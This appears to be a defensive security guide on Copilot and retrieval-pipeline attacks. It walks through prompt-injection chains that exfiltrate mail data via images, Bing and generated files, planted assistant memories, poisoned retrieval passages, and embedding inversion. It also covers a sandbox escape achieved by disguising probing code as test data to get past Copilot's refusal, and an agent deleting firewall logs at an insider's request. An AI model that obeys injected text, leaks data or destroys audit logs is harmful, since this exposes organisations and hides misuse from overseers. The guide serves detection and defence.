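In Varonis's demonstration, the stolen text was the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time sign-in codes, and according to The Next Web, these codes may still be valid for several minutes after they arrive. An attacker who already has the user's password could use the code to complete the sign-in.

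Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June. Between 29 July and 20 August, Cato reported its three chains. Like SearchLeak, one of them sent data out through an image and Bing, but it needed no click, so the June fix evidently did not close every path to Bing. SecurityLab.ru, a Russian security news site, notes the similarity between the two channels.

An allowlist can still be unsafe if a domain on it hosts a service that fetches an address on request, such as a link preview, an image resizer, a translation page or a redirect, because any such service can act as a relay. Taler recommends reviewing allowlists for such domains. A company can do this for its own chat assistants, where its developers write the policy, but it cannot change the policy of Microsoft's page.

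### Leaks that start on the vendor's servers

Blocking every remote image in the browser would not have stopped two of the ReLeak chains. In one, the injected instructions made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link containing confidential data. Microsoft's systems then accessed the link while processing files in the background in OneDrive and SharePoint. SecurityLab.ru reports that in Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Because the request came from Microsoft's servers, it would not have appeared in the company's own proxy and endpoint records.

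The other chain used Copilot's code interpreter. Language models are unreliable at calculation, so for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet, Copilot writes a short Python program and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allows no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaws extended to them.

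ChatMate went further into the same part of the system. Copilot refused to run code that appeared to be exploring its surroundings, such as a program that lists running processes, so Lahav's team compressed such code and presented it as test data for measuring decompression speed. Copilot usually unpacked and ran the code, although in rare cases it inspected the contents first and declined. The researchers then gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox and broke out to the host machine. Callahan reports that the underlying flaw, CVE-2026-32193, was in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for running containers, and that Microsoft paid a bounty of $48,000.

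This let the attacker send a prompt to the victim's Copilot, read the complete answer and choose the next prompt accordingly. Rubrik calls this "remote prompt execution". It makes theft more efficient than in EchoLeak, where the attacker had to write the instructions in advance without knowing what the mailbox contained. An attacker who sees each answer can, for example, ask which projects exist and then request the contract for the most valuable one.

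Rubrik describes ChatMate as the first publicly documented case, but Lahav acknowledges that an earlier attack, Reprompt, was similar. Varonis found Reprompt in Copilot Personal, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. It also sent follow-up instructions based on earlier answers, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access, whereas ChatMate first had to break out of an isolated environment. With either attack, closing the chat window may not end the attack, so an analyst should also ask for the session and the account's access to be suspended.

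### Memory that an attacker has changed

Most of these attacks end when the vendor fixes the flaw, but an altered memory can outlast the fix because the assistant rereads its saved notes in later chats. Varonis published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot Personal to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text as a note about the user.

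The note then affected every new conversation. Varonis warns that a planted note could bias answers, filter out information or trigger further actions. In one test, the researchers used it to make Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. If an administrator relies on an assistant to sort vulnerability reports, a single planted sentence could mislead them for months.

The usual responses to a compromised account do not remove the note, because changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device leave the assistant's memory unchanged. According to Varonis, the note has no expiry date, and writing it produces no log entry that security tools would flag. Microsoft's fix of 18 August closed the route Varonis used to plant notes, but Varonis does not report that the fix removed notes already saved.

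Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-24299), which planted memories in the assistant and sent data out through an HTML preview. According to a daily.dev summary, a single compromise could leak material from any later Copilot conversation, and one of the main dangers was that memories were saved without audit logs. Microsoft patched these flaws in early 2026.

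If an assistant may have processed a hostile page or email, the analyst should open its memory settings with the user, copy the entries as evidence, and delete any that the user does not recognise. A planted entry can look harmless, such as "The user prefers invoices from this supplier to go through without delay", so it is worth asking the user about each entry that could affect a decision. If nobody can account for the contents, little is lost by clearing the entire memory. For a team that does not need memory, it is simpler to turn the feature off if the product allows it.

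### Output that other software trusts

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both depended on software that acted on unchecked model output. Web developers have long known to clean a visitor's text before displaying it, since it may contain code that the browser will run. An LLM's answer needs the same treatment, because anyone whose text reached the context window may have influenced it.

The risk depends on where the answer goes. A web page may load images or run scripts contained in the answer. Chat and ticket systems often fetch a link to show a preview, so an employee who pastes an answer into a ticket could trigger a request without clicking anything. A spreadsheet may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. If a program passes the model's output to a database or a command line, the output can run as a command.

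Terminals have a less familiar version of the problem. Many coding assistants and administration tools print their answers in a terminal window, which interprets certain character sequences as control codes that set colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. In some terminals, these codes can also change the window title, write to the clipboard or create a link whose visible text differs from its address. Instructions in a malicious file could cause an assistant to print codes that hide part of its output, or that place a command on the clipboard for the administrator to paste later.

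The tool's developer can prevent this by converting control characters into visible symbols before printing them. Analysts should view saved output with a tool that does the same, such as the Unix command `cat -v`, because displaying a suspicious log directly in a terminal may execute the codes in it.

For assistants that a company builds itself, Reddy and Gujral recommend treating all output as untrusted until a separate program has checked it. The program should allow only a limited set of formatting, remove links and images that lead outside approved domains, and follow redirects to their final address before approving them. Taler adds that the check has to happen before the browser displays each piece of text. SearchLeak showed that checking the finished answer is too late.

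Scanning answers for passwords and card numbers also helps but is easier to defeat. In its demonstration, Varonis encoded the stolen data in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, partly to avoid filters that look for recognisable patterns. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging unusually long strings of random-looking characters, which would catch some encoded data but probably also flag many ordinary tracking links.

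They also set out, in theory, which defences would have stopped each part of EchoLeak. A strict content security policy would have stopped the automatic leak, and so would an image proxy that accepts only addresses carrying a valid signature from the application. The proxy works only if the application signs images it has chosen itself, because if it signs every address the model writes, it will sign the attacker's too. Labelling outside text as untrusted would not have stopped the automatic leak. Many internal assistants do not need remote images, and for them the simplest fix is to display none.

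### What a customer can do when the vendor has the fix

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They can still limit what the next flaw would expose and check whether attackers used an earlier one against them.

The first step is to limit the assistant's use of outside content. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. They mention reports that Microsoft introduced similar options after EchoLeak, and administrators should check which ones their subscription offers. This default suits a legal or finance team that mostly asks about internal documents. A purchasing team would lose much of the copilot's value, because it needs the copilot to read supplier mail.

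Turning off web access stops the assistant from reading hostile web pages and blocks the kind of web request that CoSnitch used to send data out. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, which arrived by email and sent data out through an image. It is worth doing for teams that do not need web answers, but it is not a complete defence.

Restricting what an assistant can read limits the damage whichever route an attacker uses. Rewterz, reporting on three other Copilot flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2026, advises customers to review what Copilot can access and apply least privilege. Most of that work involves shared files with overly broad permissions, but mailboxes need a separate check. Delegate access to shared mailboxes tends to accumulate as people change jobs. Old messages may contain passwords, as the test mailbox in the CoSnitch research did, and deleting them also protects against ordinary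 account theft. Sign-in methods that do not send codes by email would have made SearchLeak less valuable to an attacker.

An advisory marked "no customer action required" is easy to close unread, and formal records can lag behind events. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), a database entry for the flaw behind ChatMate, appeared on 5 June with no severity rating, two months before Rubrik explained what the flaw made possible. When Cato disclosed ReLeak, two of its three CVE records were still empty. Searching advisories by product name, without a minimum severity score, finds low-scoring entries such as SearchLeak's but can miss records that are still empty. Administrators should therefore also follow security news and the researchers' own reports, which usually have the details an analyst needs to search the logs.

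More reports of such flaws are likely, partly because AI makes them easier to find. According to SecurityLab.ru, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

When a report does appear, the analyst can look back for traces. Which ones exist depends on the route.

| Route | What to look for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email (EchoLeak, ReLeak) | Mail from an unfamiliar outside sender that Copilot opened, especially for several employees; injection flags | Purview audit log, then the message itself |
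| Hostile link (SearchLeak, CoSnitch) | Links to Copilot or its search page with long, encoded text in the address | Mail and chat logs, proxy logs, browser history |
| Image sent through Bing (SearchLeak, ReLeak) | Requests to Bing's image search that contain another web address | Proxy logs, if the proxy decrypts traffic |
| File created by Copilot (ReLeak) | New documents with links to unfamiliar domains | OneDrive and SharePoint |
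| Hostile document (ChatMate) | Hidden text in a file that an employee asked Copilot about | The file; the Copilot chat history |
| Altered memory (CoSnitch) | Notes the user does not recognise | The assistant's memory settings |

The search should start before the date researchers reported the flaw, since the flaw must already have existed by then. For EchoLeak, it would have had to start before January 2025. A company that kept logs for 90 days and began looking when the news broke on 11 June could have searched back only to mid-March. For ReLeak, the minimum period runs from late July to 15 November 2026, and a company that keeps logs for 90 days has already lost those from the start of that period.

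A clean result is only moderately reassuring, because code that sent data out of Microsoft's sandbox would have left little or nothing in the customer's network logs. For that attack chain, the hostile email may be the customer's only evidence. If such an email turns up and Copilot opened it, the analyst should assume that anything else in that conversation may have left the company, and ask Microsoft whether it has a record of an outgoing request.

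Employees may notice a problem before the logs are useful. Taler advises them to report it if Copilot starts searching their mail without being asked, and Varonis advises them to report web addresses they did not request. When a user complains about a broken image in a Copilot answer, the service desk should pass the time and the user's name to the SOC instead of just filing the complaint as a display fault, as it normally would. The SOC can then check what Copilot opened for that answer.

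## Retrieval pipelines: who can read from them and who can write to them

EchoLeak and ReLeak worked because an assistant's search retrieved an email from a stranger when an employee asked an ordinary question. Most company assistants use the same kind of search, including some that don't handle email, such as a help desk bot that answers from old tickets. For each one, an administrator can ask who can read text from the document store through the assistant and who can add text to it. Both groups tend to be larger than the system's owner expects.

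Microsoft 365 Copilot searches Microsoft's own index under the user's permissions. A company that builds its own retrieval pipeline copies its documents into a separate index and has to reproduce the permissions there, which can introduce errors that Copilot customers don't face.

### From document to answer

Suppose a company's developers build an assistant that answers questions using the HR department's SharePoint site. A program signs in to SharePoint with a service account, collects the files and splits each one into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program saves the embeddings and the text in a vector store, the database that searches them. This happens before anyone asks a question, usually on a schedule.

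When an employee asks a question, the pipeline turns the question into numbers too and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. A common measure of similarity multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

score = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question "How much leave do I get?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on holidays has (0.6, 0.8), the score is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. A passage about the canteen with (0, 1) scores 0.6. A passage that repeated the question would score 1, the highest possible for embeddings scaled like these. The pipeline inserts the top few passages into the context window, and the model uses them to write its answer.

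The similarity score depends only on meaning, not on who asks the question or who wrote the passage, and a false passage can score as well as a true one. Any check on permissions or authorship has to happen in another part of the pipeline, and an administrator can look for those checks without understanding the embedding model.

| Step | What an administrator can check |
|---|---|
| Collect | Which account reads the files, what else it can open, and who can add files to the source |
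| Split | Whether every passage keeps its file's name, owner and permissions |
| Embed | Whether the text goes to an outside provider, and under what contract |
| Store | Who can sign in to the vector store, from which networks, and where its backups are |
| Search | Whether the employee's identity goes along with each query |
| Insert | Whether a log records which passages the model received |
| Answer | Whether the answer links to its sources, and whether a test account gets only what it should |

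### Old sharing mistakes become answers

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot deployment. A typical cause is a file or site shared with "everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains the entire workforce. Microsoft lists this group among the usual problems. People choose it because it is quicker than naming individual colleagues, and nobody changes it later.

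Suppose a company has 10,000 files, and employees have mistakenly shared 3% of them, or 300 files, with the whole company. Before the company introduced an assistant, an employee could open any of the 300 but had to know where to look or search patiently. Now the same employee can ask what the company plans to do about the Leeds office, and the assistant can answer if one of those files contains the plan. The permissions haven't changed, but finding the file now takes almost no effort.

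Perhaps ten of the 300 files are about pay or redundancies, and many of the others will be canteen menus and old slide decks. A random sample of 100 files would contain about three overshared ones, and would miss them all only about one time in twenty. Checking a sample takes an afternoon and can show management that the problem exists. Searching from an ordinary employee's account for words such as "salary", "redundancy" and "disciplinary" is a better way to find the ten sensitive files, which a sample would miss.

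*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that his company had seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. He argues that older permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, and that this effort does not deter agents.

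Staff may also misread what they see. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, an NHS worker describes opening Copilot for the first time and finding HR folders, letters and files with patient information. The worker feared they had just exposed the data to the internet and shut Copilot down. The account is unverified, and the worker may already have had access to the files. A service desk that gets such a call should note which files appeared before reassuring the caller, because the list shows which permissions need attention.

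Worry about oversharing is delaying deployments. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by CoreView, which sells management software for Microsoft 365. Two-thirds said their organisation had delayed or cancelled Copilot over the possible exposure of confidential data. Of those, 73% (about half of all respondents) cited the risk that AI would bring up confidential internal information. The survey measured concern, not how often such exposure happens.

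Delay doesn't fix the permissions, and cleaning up every site first could take years. Microsoft's *Episode 1*, a guide for customers on the cheaper E3 licence, begins with a pilot of two to four days for users whose content carries little risk. Administrators export a list of the 100 most visited SharePoint sites and review those first. This makes sense for everyday exposure, but the most damaging file may well be on a site that hardly anybody visits. HR, legal and finance sites should therefore go on the list whatever their traffic.

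Microsoft also offers tools to use while the clean-up continues. Data access governance reports list sites that may hold overshared or sensitive content. Restricted SharePoint Search temporarily limits Copilot's search to a list of approved sites. Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen sites from Copilot and from company-wide search. Hiding a site is a sensible short-term measure, but it does not change who can open the site. An employee with an old link can still read everything there until the owner corrects the sharing.

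### The confidential-mail fault of early 2026

An administrator can also define a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and write a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Some organisations rely heavily on this control. An NHS policy tells staff that Copilot can access everything they have permission to view except what they label "Official Sensitive".

In early 2026 such rules failed for part of the mailbox. In notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not seem to be affected. Sent replies usually contain the messages they answer, so Copilot Chat could probably read other people's words too, as TechRadar's *Microsoft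 admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes.

Customers had first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, it was unclear whether that was the date of the first complaints or of the update that broke the rule. Microsoft began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February, but the fix had still not reached some customers on 19 February. The notice described the fault as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and drew little attention for two weeks.

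Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the messages were the user's own. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept, since Copilot did not follow a policy that customers had set. The practical harm was probably small in most companies, but it could be larger where a rule is meant to keep certain text out of any AI system, for example under a client contract.

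Office 365 for IT Pros describes a simple check. After Microsoft had fixed the fault, the author sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The fault had affected the author's own organisation, and he learned of it only from a reader's comment.

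Anyone reading that reply could still tell that something about Project Bunny existed. For a takeover or a round of dismissals, even the existence of a document may be secret. Such a file is safer where ordinary employees have no permission to open it, with a label as a second barrier. Microsoft has since announced a standard message for whenever a DLP rule keeps content from Copilot, which makes it easier for a tester or the service desk to recognise a working rule.

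### When the index has its own permissions

The program that collects files for the HR assistant needs an account that can open them all, and often much more. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, for example, requires an application permission called Sites.FullControl.All to read SharePoint content along with its access lists. Anyone who steals that application's credentials can get into every SharePoint site in the company. The credentials deserve the same protection as an administrator's password, including an alert if someone uses them from an unfamiliar address.

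If the developers copy only the text, everyone who can use the assistant can read every passage in the index. The source files still have their restrictions, so an administrator who inspects SharePoint will find nothing wrong. Developers can avoid this in several ways, which differ mainly in when the system checks permissions.

| Where the check takes place | When an employee loses access to a file | Main weakness |
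|---|---|---|
| At indexing: the index takes only files that all users of the assistant may read | The file remains in the index until someone removes it | One misfiled document reaches every user |
| At query time, against permissions copied into the index | The old permission applies until the next successful update | Missed updates; passages without permissions |
| At query time, against the source system itself | The change normally applies at once | Slower searches; no results if the source is unavailable |

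For a small collection with one audience, such as the staff handbook, checking permissions at indexing is enough and needs the least maintenance. For a collection with several audiences, the pipeline has to check permissions on each query. Developers can write that check themselves by adding a filter with the user's name and groups to every search. Microsoft notes that they must then work out which groups are nested inside others and adjust the logic when people change roles. Forgetting one group can hide a document from people who need it or expose it to people who shouldn't see it.

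Azure AI Search can do the comparison itself, in a preview version that Microsoft does not recommend for every production use. The indexer copies each file's access list into the index, and the search service compares the list with the identity in the user's sign-in token. According to Microsoft's documentation, if someone changes the permissions of a single SharePoint file that has its own access list, the next successful indexer run picks up the change. But if someone changes the permissions of a whole folder, library or site, files that inherit them keep their old permissions in the index until an administrator starts a separate refresh.

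This default is unfortunate because administrators usually fix permissions at folder or site level. Suppose HR finds that all employees can open a folder of 400 pay letters and removes the company-wide group from its permissions. SharePoint blocks access immediately and HR closes the ticket, but the assistant can go on answering from the letters for weeks. The ticket should stay open until someone has run the refresh and checked from an ordinary account that the assistant no longer answers from the letters.

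Microsoft's documentation is less clear about what happens when an employee leaves a group. According to one page, the search service looks up group membership when the query arrives. Another page lists group changes among those that take effect only after the index is updated. A company that relies on former group members losing access quickly should test this with an account it can move in and out of a group.

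Splitting files into passages adds another risk, because the access list and sensitivity label belong to the file, while the search returns passages. Microsoft warns that the service does not filter passages by sensitivity label unless the developers copy the label to each passage. An administrator can ask the developers to show ten passages from a restricted file, with the permission fields visible, and to explain any empty field.

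Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and 32 per file in Azure Data Lake Storage, and Microsoft says the service might not enforce entries beyond those limits. Granting access to groups instead of individuals keeps access lists short.

In the most serious failure in this documentation, two preview versions from 2025 returned all documents if the application signed in with its own key and sent no user token. A developer who forgot the token would have seen good answers and no error messages, even though the assistant was ignoring every restriction. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a query without a user token now returns only documents open to everyone. Developers with a particular permission can still request unrestricted results for troubleshooting, so someone should review which accounts have it.

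### Files that outlive their deletion

Deleting a file from SharePoint or a storage account doesn't necessarily delete its passages from the index. Microsoft calls the remaining passages "orphaned" documents. In some set-ups, an administrator has to flag the file for deletion, run the indexer to remove the passages, and only then delete the file. If the file is deleted first, the indexer can't identify which passages to remove, and someone has to delete them by hand.

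Two users of Microsoft's services have reported problems with deleted documents. Greentree, in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, described a pipeline with two indexes in which a deleted document disappeared from the first but stayed in the second, which held the split passages used for answers. On the same forum, lakshmi (2024), in *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, reported that an assistant kept answering from a deleted document even after the user reset the indexer and ran it again. Two forum posts aren't enough to tell how common the problem is, but both users appear to have followed a reasonable procedure.

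An assistant that retrieves outdated passages may quote last year's expenses limit, or reveal data about a former employee whose records the company was legally obliged to erase. Copies can also remain in backups of the vector store, in saved answers that the application reuses, and in employees' chat histories. A deletion procedure for personal data should list all these places. It should also record how long removal actually takes, because a nightly indexing schedule does not show a regulator when the data was removed.

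### Who can write to the collection

Many more people can change a collection's contents than its owner tends to assume. Any employee may be able to edit the wiki. Customers write support tickets, and a form on the public website may save attachments to a folder that the indexer reads. Anyone who can write to any of these sources can plant false information or an instruction for the model, as in the zero-click mail attacks on Copilot.

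*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of planted facts. In its experiments, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, but cannot see the document collection or query the search component or the model. The search must find the planted text for that question, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. To get the text found, the researchers started it with the question itself, which makes its embedding very similar to the question's. To get the wrong answer, they had a language model write a passage of about 30 words presenting that answer as a fact, which took two or three attempts on average.

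They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in three public collections. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, the Google model they used by default, and includes two simpler attacks for comparison.

| Collection | Texts in it | Correct answers before the attack | PoisonedRAG succeeded | False passage without the question | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 69% | 62% |
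| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 57% | 71% |

A large collection gave little protection, because the search returns only the few texts closest to the question. The false passages worked fairly well even without the copied question, which suggests that an honest mistake or an outdated page could mislead an assistant similarly. A filter that looks for instructions to the model would not catch a plain false statement. Zou and colleagues also tried two defences, rewording the text and checking for unnatural language, and judged both insufficient.

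For each question, the attacker had planted five passages and the search returned five, so about 96% of the passages the model received in the Natural Questions test came from the attacker. Few models could give the right answer under those conditions. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates don't measure the risk for a current product. But the test questions were about public facts, which may have been in a model's training data. No model has been trained on the company's own bank details or the name of its payroll contact, so even the newest model has to get internal facts from the passages it receives.

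*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the attacker less to work with than earlier research did, allowing only one planted text per question. This is closer to what someone could do by editing a single wiki page. If the search returns five passages, the other four may be legitimate, and the planted text has to outweigh them. The paper reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, manipulated answers on several datasets and did better than earlier attacks. *BiRD* (2026) describes another recent attack, ReGENT, which repeatedly revises a planted document based on the target system's responses and rewards versions that read naturally, so a reviewer looking for odd wording would probably miss it.

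### How far the defences go

RAG Security Bench, the broadest comparison, tested 13 poisoning methods and seven defences on five datasets. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that the benchmark found combinations of defences worked better than any single one but still left some risk. The paper also argues that a collection's subject matter affects how hard poisoned documents are to detect, and that most evaluations neglect this. For example, it reports that RAGuard, a defence that retrieves extra passages and discards fragments with unusual wording, had limited effect on technical collections. A likely reason is that legitimate technical documents also contain unusual text, such as error codes and part numbers. An IT department's ticket archive is a technical collection too, so a vendor's results on Wikipedia articles may not apply to it.

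Some defences require access that most customers don't have. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses the model's internal activity to detect poisoned answers, but a company that uses a model through a provider's API normally can't see that activity. *BiRD* instead works on the ranking of the retrieved passages, which a company can change if it runs its own search component.

Even a good score for blocked attacks can mislead a buyer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) criticises the usual practice of counting how many known attacks a defence stops. A defence can stop the attacker's answer and still leave the user without the right one, or spoil answers to questions that nobody attacked. The paper's method compares four matched answers for each question to show which errors the defence prevented, which it introduced and how it affected clean queries. An administrator comparing products can run a small version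 of this test by asking 50 ordinary questions with the filter on and off, and counting how many correct answers the filter turns into wrong ones. Employees will notice those errors long before they notice a prevented attack.

Restricting who can write to the pipeline is simpler than any of these defences and will probably achieve more for most companies. The indexer can take only approved versions of wiki pages, so that an edit reaches the assistant only after the page's owner has accepted it. Customers' tickets and website uploads can go into a separate index that the HR or finance assistant does not search. Microsoft mentions DLP rules that exclude external email from the material Copilot uses to answer, which may suit teams that don't need to ask about outside mail.

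Requiring approval for edits slows the wiki down, and some teams will dislike it. A reasonable compromise is to require it only for pages that people act on without further checks, such as those covering bank details, password resets and emergency contacts. For payments, it is better still for the assistant to send the employee to the supplier record in the finance system instead of answering from documents. Everywhere else, each answer should show the source page, who last edited it and when. A reader who sees that someone changed the page yesterday has a reason to hesitate. These details also help teams find and remove planted text after an incident.

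### The vector store is a database

A vector store usually contains the full text of every passage next to its embedding, because the pipeline needs the text to insert it into the context window. Anyone who can read the store can therefore read the documents without going through the assistant or its permission checks. An attacker with write access can also plant passages that exist in no source file, so a review of SharePoint or the wiki would not find them. Teams sometimes treat the store as a technical by-product of an AI project and protect it less carefully than they would a customer database.

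The retrieval store needs the same access checks as any other database. An administrator should try to reach it from outside the company network, for example over a phone's mobile connection, and should get no response. From inside the network, the store should refuse any request without credentials. Developers sometimes start a test copy without a password and leave it running after the project goes live, so the checks should include development servers. Usually only the indexer needs to write to the store. The application that answers questions mostly reads from it, so it can use a read-only key.

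Organisations that share a store, as they may when using a software supplier's AI feature, risk exposing their documents to each other. OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks includes a category for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. According to SC Media's summary, an attacker may be able to infer information about another customer's documents in a shared system even when authentication is in place. A supplier may keep all customers' passages in one index and use a filter to separate them, or may give each customer a separate index. With a shared index, a query that lacks the filter can search every customer's documents. Customers should ask which arrangement they have and how the supplier tests it.

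Security Boulevard (2025) describes "embedding inversion", in which an attacker recovers sensitive information from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. In outline, the attacker guesses a text, runs it through the same embedding model, compares the result with the stolen embedding and improves the guess. Confirming a suspicion is even easier, because the attacker can embed the sentence "Anna Berg is being dismissed" and check whether the store already contains a very similar embedding. How much text the attacker can recover depends on the embedding model, the length of the passage and whether the attacker can use the same model. Short passages are generally easier to reconstruct than long ones.

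Inversion matters most where developers have stored embeddings without the text, perhaps believing that this makes the data anonymous. The safe rule is to give embeddings the same classification as the documents they came from. This rule also covers backups, exports sent to a supplier for debugging, and embeddings of documents the company has promised to delete.

### A test with two accounts

A service desk employee can test most of a pipeline's read access in an hour or two, plus some waiting time, without access to the pipeline itself. The test requires two ordinary accounts. Account A belongs to a group that may open a restricted folder, and account B does not. Neither should have administrator rights, because those could hide the problem the test is meant to find.

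The tester writes five short documents, each about an invented project with an invented number, such as "The Tallow Bridge project has a budget of 48,213 euros". The names and numbers must appear nowhere else in the company or on the web, so that a correct answer can only have come from the test document. The documents should contain no real secrets.

| Test document | Account A should get | Account B should get | A wrong result suggests |
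|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a folder open to everyone | The number | The number | The index has not taken in the document yet, or search is not working |
| 2. In the restricted folder | The number | Nothing | The index has lost the source's permissions |
| 3. In the open folder, with a label that AI must not process | A refusal or a standard notice | The same | The label or DLP rule is not working |
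| 4. In a subfolder open to everyone, which the tester later closes to B | The number | The number, then nothing | The index has not picked up the inherited change |
| 5. In the open folder; the tester later deletes it | The number, then nothing | The number, then nothing | An orphaned passage or a saved answer remains |

1. Wait until both accounts get the right number for document 1. Until then, "nothing found" for the other documents means nothing.
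2. From each account, ask about every document in a new chat, once with the project's name and once without it, for example "Which bridge projects have a budget?". Search by meaning can find a passage that a search for the name would miss.
3. Remove B's access to the subfolder of document 4 by changing the folder and not the file. Delete document 5.
4. Ask again after an hour, a day and a week, always in a new chat, since an old one still contains the earlier answers. If the assistant has memory, turn it off for both accounts.
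5. Write down when each answer disappeared. That is the real delay after a change of access or a deletion, whatever the schedule promises.

The answer alone can be misleading, because the model may have received a forbidden passage and happened not to use it. If the application shows its sources or logs the passages it retrieved, the tester should look for document 2 among those for account B. If neither is available, asking the question five times in slightly different words makes a false pass less likely.

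For mail, the tester can repeat the Project Bunny check with a labelled message in each of three folders: Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts. A company that had run this check weekly in January 2026 would probably have found the fault before Microsoft's notice appeared.

To test write access, account B edits a harmless page that it is allowed to change, such as one listing the opening hours of an invented room, and account A then asks the assistant about the room. If the new hours appear in the answer within minutes and without anyone's approval, everyone who can edit that page can change what the assistant tells the whole company. Whether that is acceptable depends on the page. Repeating the test with a copy of the emergency contacts page, kept in a test area with the same editing rules, is usually enough to decide.

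A failure on document 2 justifies switching the assistant off for that collection until the developers have found the cause, because real files in the same folder are probably just as exposed. The other failures can normally wait a few days if the affected content is not sensitive. The tester should repeat the test after every change to the indexer, the permissions or the product version. At the end, the tester should delete the documents and check from both accounts that the Tallow Bridge project is gone.

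## Deciding what an agent may do

A retrieval assistant can mislead people or show them files they should not see, but it doesn't change anything. The invoice agent in accounts can change supplier records, prepare payments and send mail. The damage it could do depends mostly on choices its builder made, perhaps without much thought: the identity it uses, its tools, whether it can change data or only read it, how long its credentials last, and which actions need a person's approval. An administrator can review all of these without knowing how the model works.

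### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can sign in as the employee it works for, through a service account that several programs share, or under its own identity.

| Identity | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The agent can reach only what the user can; there is no new account to manage | It inherits every old group membership; logs may not separate its actions from the user's |
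| A shared service account | Quick to set up; keeps working when people leave | It tends to collect the rights of every program that uses it; nobody can switch off one agent alone |
| Its own | Its rights can match one task; logs name the agent | Someone has to create, review and eventually delete it |

The user's identity suits an assistant that works while the employee is present, such as the purchasing department's copilot. It is a poor choice for the invoice agent, which runs unattended with all the access its builder has collected. A shared account is the hardest option to justify. If three automations use it and one deletes a folder, the log may show only the account name, and an analyst who disables the account stops all three.

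On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published guidance on agents, often called the Five Eyes guidance after the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates.

Giving an agent a separate identity does not solve the confused deputy problem. In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent permission to write anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch on all of them and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow it to and the system doesn't check whether the insider belongs to the privileged IT group.

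To prevent this, a program outside the model can compare the agent's permissions with those of the person making the request, and permit only actions that both allow. Microsoft's identity system works this way for "delegated" permissions, where an application acts for a signed-in user. With "application" permissions there is no signed-in user, so only the application's own rights count. The consent list shows which kind of permission an agent has. If an agent takes requests from many employees but has application permissions, an administrator should find out how it checks who is asking.

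### Tools, write access and credentials

A well-designed tool has limits that injected text cannot change. For example, a general mail tool accepts any address the model supplies, while a narrower one accepts a supplier number and looks up the address in the finance system. An agent can use either to reply to a supplier, but only the general tool lets it send the reply to a stranger. Narrow tools take longer to build, and users soon think of tasks the tools don't cover, so builders are tempted to give an agent a command line, which can do almost anything.

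The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to stop agents from changing their own privileges. The list matters partly because a tool can itself be malicious.

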